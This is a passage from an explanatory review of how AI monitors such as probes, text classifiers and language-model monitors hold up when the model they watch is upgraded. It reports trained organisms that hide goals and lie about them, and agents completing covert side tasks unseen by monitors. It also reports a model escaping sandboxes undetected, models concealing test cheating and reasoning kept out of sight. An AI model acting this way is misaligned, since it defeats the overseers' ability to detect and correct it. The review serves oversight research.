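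The maths organism is the exception in both sets of tests, and it shows how hard these labels are to get right. With the chain of thought removed, the axial probe's AUROC on the organism's denials was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when Hollinsworth and colleagues first had the organism answer a maths question, so that the conversation contained an example of its behaviour. They suggest that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal until something in the conversation brings it up. If so, the probe was right about many of the denials it appeared to miss. Or the probe may need a visible example of the behaviour, which the wrong answer now provides.

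### When the text gives nothing away

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines this second possibility. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and chains of thought, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points across three tests covering deliberate underperformance, sycophancy and bias. On model organisms that never mention the behaviour in their outputs, probes reached an AUROC of 0.51 for underperformance and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the tests with no text removed.

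One explanation is that the probes had been detecting clues in the text all along, much as a language-model monitor would. If so, a stronger model that hides its intentions better would escape them. The other explanation, which Cooney and colleagues raise as an objection, is that an organism that never mentions its behaviour may have no belief about it for a probe to find. In that case, a stronger model that hides its intentions better might be easier to detect than the organisms, because it would know what it was doing. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need an organism that keeps silent about a belief they can verify in some other way, but verifying a silent belief is itself a kind of lie detection.

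The eighth organism provides some evidence that probes can work without textual clues. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe separated its false denials from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997, even though the chain of thought had been removed and the conversation had never included the instructions. When one line of the system prompt identified the user as a free customer, the organism stopped promoting the company, and the AUROC for the same denials fell to 0.745. The probe's response therefore depended on which behaviour was active, not just on the wording of the denial. Such a monitor could miss a hidden goal if a developer looks for it in a setting where the goal is inactive.

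In another test, a hint pushed models towards an answer they had not given before, and the probe had to detect when a model falsely claimed it would have given the same answer without the hint. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe was nearly perfect from Qwen3.5-9B upwards. Keeping the reasoning raised scores on the other two model families, but some of that increase may come from the text, since the reasoning mentioned the hint in at least 98% of the deceptive cases and only 60% to 74% of the honest ones. The questions were also multiple-choice with known answers, so a text monitor given the right answers could spot many of the same lies.

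The test closest to spontaneous lying used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. Nobody instructed the models to lie during the test or fine-tuned them to do so. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except Qwen3.5-2B. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that a judge considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions. A probe whose scores depended only on the question could therefore get a high AUROC without detecting lies.

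Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, so this test also shows how well a threshold set on old text works on a new model. On the Qwen models from 9B to 397B, the axial probe flagged at least 86% of the deceptive answers and no more than 4% of the truthful ones. On Kimi K3, it flagged every deceptive answer and no truthful ones, while the LinearEnsemble probe flagged only 17% of the deceptive ones. On Qwen3.5-2B, the axial probe flagged most of the truthful answers as well.

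## Classifiers and language-model monitors that read a stronger model's text

A developer can attach a text classifier or a language-model monitor to a new model without changing anything, because its input is still a transcript. But the monitor can still fail if the stronger model's text differs from the examples it learned from, if it can't follow the work it is judging, or if the stronger model no longer writes down the reasoning that would have exposed its misbehaviour.

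### Text that differs from the training examples

The most detailed evidence on unfamiliar text comes from an experiment that changed the monitor's task rather than the model it monitored. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters as monitors. Each training example paired a transcript with a yes-or-no question, and the model learned to answer with a single token, 1 or 0. The monitor's score was the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0.

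One training set had 50,000 synthetic conversations, and the question was whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The test used transcripts from ControlArena, in which AI agents carry out tasks and sometimes take a dangerous action that nobody requested. The monitor therefore had to go from judging users' intentions to judging an agent's conduct. Martin and Roger measured how much of the benefit of training carried over:

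$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{cyber}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untrained}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ControlArena}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Training on the cyber conversations gave 75% as much improvement as training on other ControlArena transcripts. Training on chemical harm or film reviews gave less. Rewording the question or changing the answers to "yes" and "no" made no difference, so the monitor had learned more than a response to one prompt.

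These results are encouraging for a developer who has thousands of old transcripts and only a few from the new model. Martin and Roger added cyber conversations to a small set of ControlArena transcripts, and performance on ControlArena was still rising when the cyber examples outnumbered the ControlArena ones by 14 to 1.

Fine-tuning can make a monitor worse at following its instructions. A model trained to flag only cyberattacks began to flag chemical harms and misinformation too. In another test, Martin and Roger trained a model to recognise harmful requests and then asked it whether the user in a conversation was French. It repeatedly answered yes when the conversation was harmful, although it had answered correctly before training.

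That second failure appeared when the new transcripts closely resembled the training data, as they usually do after a model upgrade. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a monitor on the predecessor's known forms of misbehaviour, then finds a new form in the successor and adds it to the monitor's prompt. The monitor may keep looking for the old forms. Martin and Roger largely fixed both problems by training the monitor on general instructions after the classification training. The order mattered because their classification examples supplied about 3,000 answer tokens in total and the general instructions about 800 million, so mixing the two diluted the classification training.

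### A safety harness moved from Claude Haiku to GPT-5.3-Codex

*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) developed a safety harness on Claude Haiku 4.5 and then applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex in a small test. The harness is only partly a monitor. It scans requests for signs of harm and can block a reply, but it also adds safety guidance to the model's prompt and marks outside documents as untrusted. An automated process revised the harness over several rounds, using Haiku's failures.

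Khan and colleagues tested both models on the same 150 items, with these results:

| | Haiku, no harness | Haiku, harness | GPT-5.3-Codex, no harness | GPT-5.3-Codex, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections that succeeded | 8.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 10.7% |
| Unsafe responses to all attacks | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 25.2% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

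On GPT-5.3-Codex, the harness stopped some prompt injections but let through eight of 75 harmful requests instead of one. Overall, it corrected four failures and introduced ten. If the harness had no real effect and each changed result were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time, so the overall rise in failures is not statistically significant.

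A plausible reason, though, is that Haiku refused many harmless requests, and both revisions that survived testing told the model to be less cautious about certain tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex refused none of the harmless requests, so this advice could not improve it. Similarly, if a developer loosens a pure monitor's rules to stop false alarms on one model, the looser rules may let through misbehaviour by the next.

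The scoring also had a transfer problem. Haiku judged GPT-5.3-Codex's replies, and in a later round Khan and colleagues found that it had counted some summaries as successful injections just because they mentioned the injected text. After correcting this, they tested a revised harness on 290 new items. GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe rate was 1.9% with the harness and 2.3% without it, again not a significant difference. By then, however, they were checking each revision on both models, so this did not test a harness developed on Haiku alone. In another test on six models, the revised harness significantly reduced unsafe responses only on the two weakest.

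### Monitors that cannot follow the work

A monitor can detect that an agent has done something other than its task even if the monitor couldn't do the task itself. To do so, it has to read the whole transcript, work out roughly what each step is for, and identify the steps that don't belong to the task.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) compared monitors ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, gave agents a main task and told them to complete a side task without alerting the monitor. It used six main tasks and nine side tasks, most of them short. The monitor saw the main task's instructions and the agent's transcript, and estimated the probability that the agent had been doing something else. METR set a separate threshold for each agent-monitor pair so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which that agent had no side task.

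METR ranked the models by time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer time horizons more often completed a side task without being caught.

The transcripts show several kinds of failure. GPT-4 Turbo overlooked an agent that downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes, and put the probability of a side task at zero. GPT-4o noticed the same tool but judged that it might be part of the main task. GPT-5 caught nearly all completed side tasks of the clearer, longer kinds. It mostly failed when the agent did the work in reasoning the monitor couldn't see, leaving little for any monitor to find.

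Some transcripts were also too long for some of the weak monitors. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23% of them, and METR gave each of these a score of zero. This would matter more if the monitored model were upgraded to one that works on longer tasks. Splitting transcripts into chunks should help, but a monitor could then miss misbehaviour that is apparent only from several chunks together.

METR's results probably make old monitors look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because METR reset the threshold for every agent. A developer who kept the old threshold could have more false alarms or more misses. The thresholds are also noisy, because with 120 harmless runs, a 5% false-positive rate depends on about six of them. The agents also had no training in this kind of task and often behaved conspicuously, so a model that was really trying to hide something might be harder to catch.

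### The gap and the monitor's own ability

If how much a monitor catches depends only on the gap in ability between the two models, a developer can prevent a decline by upgrading the monitor whenever the monitored model improves. But if the monitored model's ability matters more than the monitor's, the monitor will gradually miss more even when both improve at the same rate.

Let $u$ be the share of side tasks that go uncaught, and let $A$ and $M$ be the number of times that the agent's and the monitor's time horizons have doubled since some starting point. A simple model is

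$$\log\frac{u}{1-u} = \alpha + \beta A - \gamma M$$

$\alpha$ sets the initial rate, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the effects of one doubling for the agent and the monitor, respectively. If $\beta = \gamma$, only the gap between the agent and the monitor matters. The table uses invented values, with 20% of side tasks uncaught at the start.

| | Only the gap matters ($\beta = \gamma = 0.6$) | The agent's ability matters more ($\beta = 0.6$, $\gamma = 0.3$) |
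|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| Agent's horizon doubles three times, monitor unchanged | 60% | 60% |
| Both horizons double three times | 20% | 38% |

METR found that when monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the agent's and monitor's time horizons predicted how often agents completed the side task undetected. That correlation would appear in both columns of the table, so it doesn't show that only the gap matters. To test that, researchers would need to compare many agent-monitor pairs with the same ratio at different levels of ability. METR's results do support the view that replacing an old monitor with a more capable one helps, at least on long agent transcripts.

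A developer could also keep the weak monitor and change how it is used. *No One Monitor Fits All* tested five models with five monitoring strategies, some of which involved questioning the agent or having models debate its conduct. GPT-5 did well just by reading the transcript. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 when it judged a debate without seeing the transcript. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, improved less whichever strategy it used. A better procedure may therefore mainly help monitors of middling ability, which are good enough to benefit from it but still need it. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, likewise found that a better-organised monitoring process can let weaker monitors oversee stronger agents.

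### Failures that have little to do with capability

Some of what looks like a weak monitor is a monitor without the right instructions, or one without the necessary information. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates these with a limit on how well any monitor can do from a single transcript. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of transcripts from acceptable runs and $P_1$ the distribution from bad runs. If $S$ is the set of transcripts that a monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is

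$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[P_0(S) + 1 - P_1(S)\right] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left[P_0(S) - P_1(S)\right] \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of transcripts. If it is 0, acceptable and bad runs produce each transcript equally often, and no monitor can beat 50%. If it is 0.2, the best possible monitor reaches 60%.

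Xu tested nine language models as monitors for leaks of one customer's data to another. In each transcript, a user asked for a personal detail and an assistant supplied one. Xu could set TV exactly by choosing how often a leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The monitors scored at chance, the best possible score, when leaked values looked like correct ones. When every leaked value was of the wrong kind, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the monitors averaged 60.9%.

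The more capable monitors were not noticeably better. The rank correlation between capability and the monitors' shortfall was 0.15, with a p-value of 0.71, although nine models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. Telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field helped much more, raising their average from 58.9% to 83.8% and closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score.

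This seems to conflict with METR's finding that more capable monitors do better, but the two tasks are very different. METR's monitors had to follow long software tasks, while Xu's read a short exchange, which even a fairly weak model can understand once it knows what to look for. Xu's monitors also ranged only from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current models. The monitor's absolute ability probably matters most when the work is long or technical, and instructions matter at every level of ability. It is still unclear whether the capability gap between the monitor and the model it reads has a separate effect.

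For some kinds of misbehaviour, one transcript is not enough, even for a stronger monitor. A model is deliberately underperforming if it would have done better under other circumstances, and a record of one run may not show this. Xu's monitors stayed at chance (50.4%) on indistinguishable leaks when told to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different. They reached 90.0% when given the results of an actual second run and a rule for comparing the runs.

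### Reasoning that is no longer written down

An agent's chain of thought often contains evidence that is missing from its actions. In METR's tests, the average monitor caught 52% of GPT-5's completed side tasks from its actions and outputs alone, and 80% when it could also read the reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. The language-model judge that Cooney and colleagues used on trained lies could also read the chain of thought. But in *No One Monitor Fits All*, agents' reasoning sometimes misled the judges on tasks where the agent had gamed its score.

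Researchers have worried that this source of evidence could disappear. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, called it promising but possibly fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI later described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this could change.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make a model's chain of thought less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains when told to. Base models that predicted text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on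 model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. It also rightly says that a model's ability to solve problems silently and its ability to leave things out of its reasoning on request are imperfect proxies for how hard it is to monitor, because a model that has these abilities may not use them on its own.

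The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found similar changes in the models it tests before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could deteriorate. Seven months later, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than expected.

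*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (Phoenix Tech, 2026) reports AISI tests in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems with an estimated time of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

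AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

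The monitor was not necessarily three times as likely to miss an escape, because an attempt counts only if the model gets out and the monitor fails to notice. The figure would also rise if Mythos were better at getting out. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Whatever the cause, a developer whose monitor reads only actions ends up with more unnoticed escapes.

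OpenAI's system card reported a drop in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought, which is more direct evidence of a decline. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for. But nobody has measured how quickly monitors' catch rates are falling across several generations of frontier models.

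### Tasks that still need written steps

A stronger model can also depend more on what it writes. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 open-weight models a puzzle in which four letters start in four numbered boxes and swap places several times. The model writes down the contents of every box after each swap and then gives the final arrangement. Xin replaced one of these states with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the later steps and the answer followed from the wrong state, the model was relying on the text.

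The table shows the results for the fully trained Qwen3 models. Guessing would get 4.2% of the answers right.

| Model | Followed the altered step | Correct without written steps, two swaps | Correct without written steps, four or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6% | 58% | 4% |

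Larger models followed the altered step much more often, partly because small models make mistakes that prevent them from carrying an altered state through to the end. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the alteration, the rate rose from 44% for the smallest model to 99.6% for the largest. In this setting, a more capable model's written steps are a better guide to how it reached its answer.

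The same table is consistent with AISI's results. Without writing, the smallest model could almost never track two swaps, but the largest did so more than half the time. With four or more swaps, every Qwen3 model was guessing. A task can therefore require written steps from one model but not from its successor, while harder tasks still require them from both. GPT-6 Astra's 40-minute maths problems suggest that much harder tasks can now be done without written steps, although the puzzle and the maths test are too different to compare directly.

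Xin's largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show where the boundary lies for frontier models. A model may also need to write down its calculations without needing to write down its motives. Xin cites evidence from MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark on which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. Monitorability was higher when the factor behind a decision shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer. A long, technically difficult act of sabotage should therefore leave more evidence in the chain of thought than a decision to give one wrong answer.

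### How training changes what a monitor can read

A single model's chain of thought can become more or less informative as training continues. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, through 800 steps of reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the monitor throughout, so the study tests an unchanged language-model monitor on models that keep improving.

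Most of the tests put a hint in the prompt, and the monitor had to infer the hint's influence from the chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues scored the monitor by multiplying its true-positive rate by its true-negative rate, a measure from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A monitor with 80% on both rates scores 0.64, while random guessing scores at most 0.25.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
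|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The monitor's results generally improved early in training, but the gains then slowed or stopped, and with maths training they partly reversed. The early figures use the best result within the first 300 steps, so random variation probably inflates them a little. The models' abilities kept improving under most types of training, but ability was only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to monitorability. Developers therefore can't tell much from a model's benchmark scores about whether an existing chain-of-thought monitor will work on it. The training data may matter more. On Qwen3-4B, adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the best score from 0.542 to 0.639.

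Developers often train models to reason more briefly to cut costs, and this can make a successor harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to use shorter chains of thought and had another model rate how complete and readable they were. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 out of 4 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

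They then added a training stage that rewards the model when its chain of thought makes its output more predictable. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of output $i$ after chain $k$. Leaving out an adjustment for the output's length, the reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \log \frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

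Suppose there are two chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. If the output were equally likely after both chains, the reward would be 0, because reading the chain would not help predict the output. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given chain, so it can't easily earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

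The extra training recovered 56% of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length. Anwar and colleagues also tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to conceal when its code cheated on tests. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheating before the extra training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false-positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The improvement came entirely from changing the monitored model, since the monitor stayed the same.

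## Training a strong monitor on labels from a weak one

An old monitor can also help to train its replacement. After an upgrade, the developer has many transcripts from the new model but few reliable labels for them. The developer can score those transcripts with the old monitor, then fine-tune a more capable model, such as a copy of the new model, to predict the scores. Researchers call the old monitor the teacher and its replacement the student. The student trains on text from the new model, which avoids the main weakness of refitting a probe on old transcripts. But some of the teacher's labels are wrong, so the method is only worthwhile if the student becomes more accurate than the teacher.

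### Why a student can beat its teacher

A strong model probably already represents the difference between, say, an honest progress report and a dishonest one. If so, the labels only have to indicate which distinction the developer cares about, and they can do that even if some are wrong.

It matters a great deal whether the wrong labels follow a pattern. Suppose the teacher misses a share $m$ of bad transcripts and flags a share $a$ of harmless ones, both at random. A student that fits the labels as well as possible scores each transcript with the probability that the teacher flags it:

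$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{bad}) = 1 - m, \qquad P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless}) = a$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $a = 0.01$, the student gives every bad transcript a score of 0.70 and every harmless one 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly, although the teacher missed 30% of the bad ones. This result requires a lot of data and a student that can tell the two kinds of transcript apart.

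Now suppose the teacher's misses are exactly the transcripts in which an agent hides sabotage in a configuration file. The teacher's error rates haven't changed, but its misses now follow a rule that a strong model can learn. The student fits the labels best by giving those transcripts a very low score, so it misses the same 30%.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment on which later work builds. They were at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they let a weak model stand in for the people. For most tasks, the procedure was:

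1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels for half of the data, then have it label the other half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune the larger model on true labels instead, to see how well it can do. The result is the strong ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

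If the weak supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 82% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is $12/20 = 0.6$. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's wrong labels did not lower the student's accuracy. PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 72%, a chance fluctuation of one percentage point in the student's accuracy would change PGR by 0.5.

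The students and supervisors were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. With ordinary fine-tuning, the students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Typical PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
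| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap is small | Falls |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little |

A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Of the three tasks, this is the most like monitoring, because it involves judging text that a model wrote. It also gave the worst results, and Burns and colleagues could not explain why they were so much worse than those on the language benchmarks.

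They got much better results on the benchmarks by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. Let $f$ be the student's predicted probability, $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for differing from a target. The auxiliary confidence loss is

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

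This is the same as training towards a blend of the two targets, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value used for the largest students, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, which is close to the student's own estimate. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made results slightly worse for the smaller students.

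The method would need changes before a developer could use it for a monitor. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suits balanced benchmarks. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, only about one in 300 batches of 32 transcripts contains a bad one, but half of every batch would still count as positive. They note that the threshold should match the actual class balance, but they also got poor results from confidence losses on highly unbalanced data.

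Two other methods helped on particular tasks. In chess, training worked better when a large gap between the weak and strong models was split into several steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one. A developer might do the same with a monitor across successive releases. The extra steps brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling. Reward modelling did improve when the student was first fine-tuned on the chatbot replies without any preference labels, which raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A developer could do something similar with unlabelled transcripts from the new model.

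The student can also be a probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. Burns and colleagues saw the same general pattern when they used probes for both the weak and the strong model. Probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models first fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning the whole model may have wider benefits, since Martin and Roger found that training models to classify also improved the summaries they wrote.

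### Gain through disagreement

A student that reproduced every label would be exactly as accurate as its teacher, so any improvement has to come from disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees. If $d$ is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

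$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. In a two-dimensional example, each possible set of predictions is a point on a plane, and the student can only reach points on the horizontal axis. The teacher is at (3, 4). Training moves the student to (3, 0), the point on the axis closest to the teacher, where its squared disagreement with the teacher is 16.

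| Where the truth lies | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), which the student can reach | 25 | 9 |
| (0, 4), which it can't | 9 | 25 |

In the first case, the student drops the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent and keeps the rest, so it improves on the teacher by exactly 16. The second case breaks the theorem's main assumption, that the student can represent the truth. The student and teacher still disagree by 16, but now the student is worse by that amount. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they had models with good internal representations teach models with poor ones. They also found that a larger network can have the poorer representation if it had too little pretraining data.

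The theorem also requires the functions the student can learn to form a convex set, meaning that the student can learn any blend of two of them. This holds for training a final linear layer but not for fine-tuning a whole network, although some of Charikar and colleagues' experiments suggest that the result still roughly holds there. The theorem uses squared error, which is unusual for classifiers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy and relaxes the convexity condition, which adds an error term. The theorem also assumes unlimited labelled data. With limited data, Charikar and colleagues' bound gains a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many examples.

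In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, a student's gain over its teacher closely tracked its disagreement with that teacher, but the inequality did not hold exactly. For one property, the best teacher's student should have had an error of at most 0.90 but had an error of 1.07. Subtracting the disagreement from the teacher's error still identified the best of eight students.

That calculation needs the teacher's true error, which a developer may not know on a new model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proved that unlabelled data can't make up for not knowing it. The paper constructed two situations in which the teachers and students make identical predictions and only the true labels differ. One of the students is better than its teacher in the first situation and worse in the second. No method can distinguish the two situations using unlabelled data alone, but a modest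 number of true labels is enough to do so.

Li and Cai also show why the most accurate old monitor may not be the best teacher. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The groups differ in whether the student can represent their largest errors. In a simulation, a teacher's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.34 with its value to the student when the errors had a pattern, and 0.70 when they didn't. These results cover linear students, squared error and synthetic data, so the exact figures won't carry over to language models.

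### Wrong labels and missing labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct errors in its training labels. Suppose the student treats an example and its neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, alike. If the example is mislabelled but many of its neighbours are labelled correctly, the student can't copy the mistake without also getting those neighbours wrong.

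Let $\alpha$ now be the teacher's error rate on one class, such as bad transcripts, and let $c$ measure how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. If the student always treats neighbours alike, the bound is

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with the teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher, which labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier trained on a pretrained model's representations of the reviews. The table shows the worst of five training runs, and the bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

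| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the teacher gave no label | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference. The last row shows that the student also did much better than chance on reviews without either word. A developer could therefore train a student only on transcripts the old monitor is sure about and still have it judge the others.

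One of the theory's conditions is that the teacher labels more than half of each class correctly. A monitor with a high alarm threshold can easily fail this by missing most bad cases, as Shire and Kim's frozen probe did after one Mistral-7B update. A developer could avoid this by using a lower threshold for labelling than for raising alarms, or by training on the raw scores, as Burns and colleagues did on the language benchmarks.

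The condition about neighbours is harder to meet. If the successor misbehaves in a new way and the old monitor misses every instance, it also mislabels paraphrases of those transcripts. A student could still recognise the behaviour from what it already knows, but this theory gives no reason to expect that.

### How closely to follow the teacher

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved limits in both directions for classifiers whose predicted probabilities are never exactly zero. With $D$ for the divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions, and $C$ a constant,

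$$\left|\,\text{student's error} - \text{teacher's error}\,\right| \le C\sqrt{D}$$

A student that follows its teacher closely will perform about as well as the teacher. Ordinary training minimizes their disagreement $D$, so training for longer can remove the differences that would have let the student outperform the teacher.

On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, but finding that point required true labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of that benefit.

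Yao and colleagues derived a similar limit for calibration, or how well a model's scores match the actual frequency of what it predicts. For a yes-or-no task, the student's calibration error can differ from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$. When $D = 0.01$, the limit is 0.10, so a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated monitor will also be badly calibrated. In their experiments, more capable students tended to have larger calibration errors. A developer should therefore choose a new threshold for the student rather than reuse the teacher's.

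### AI agents as researchers

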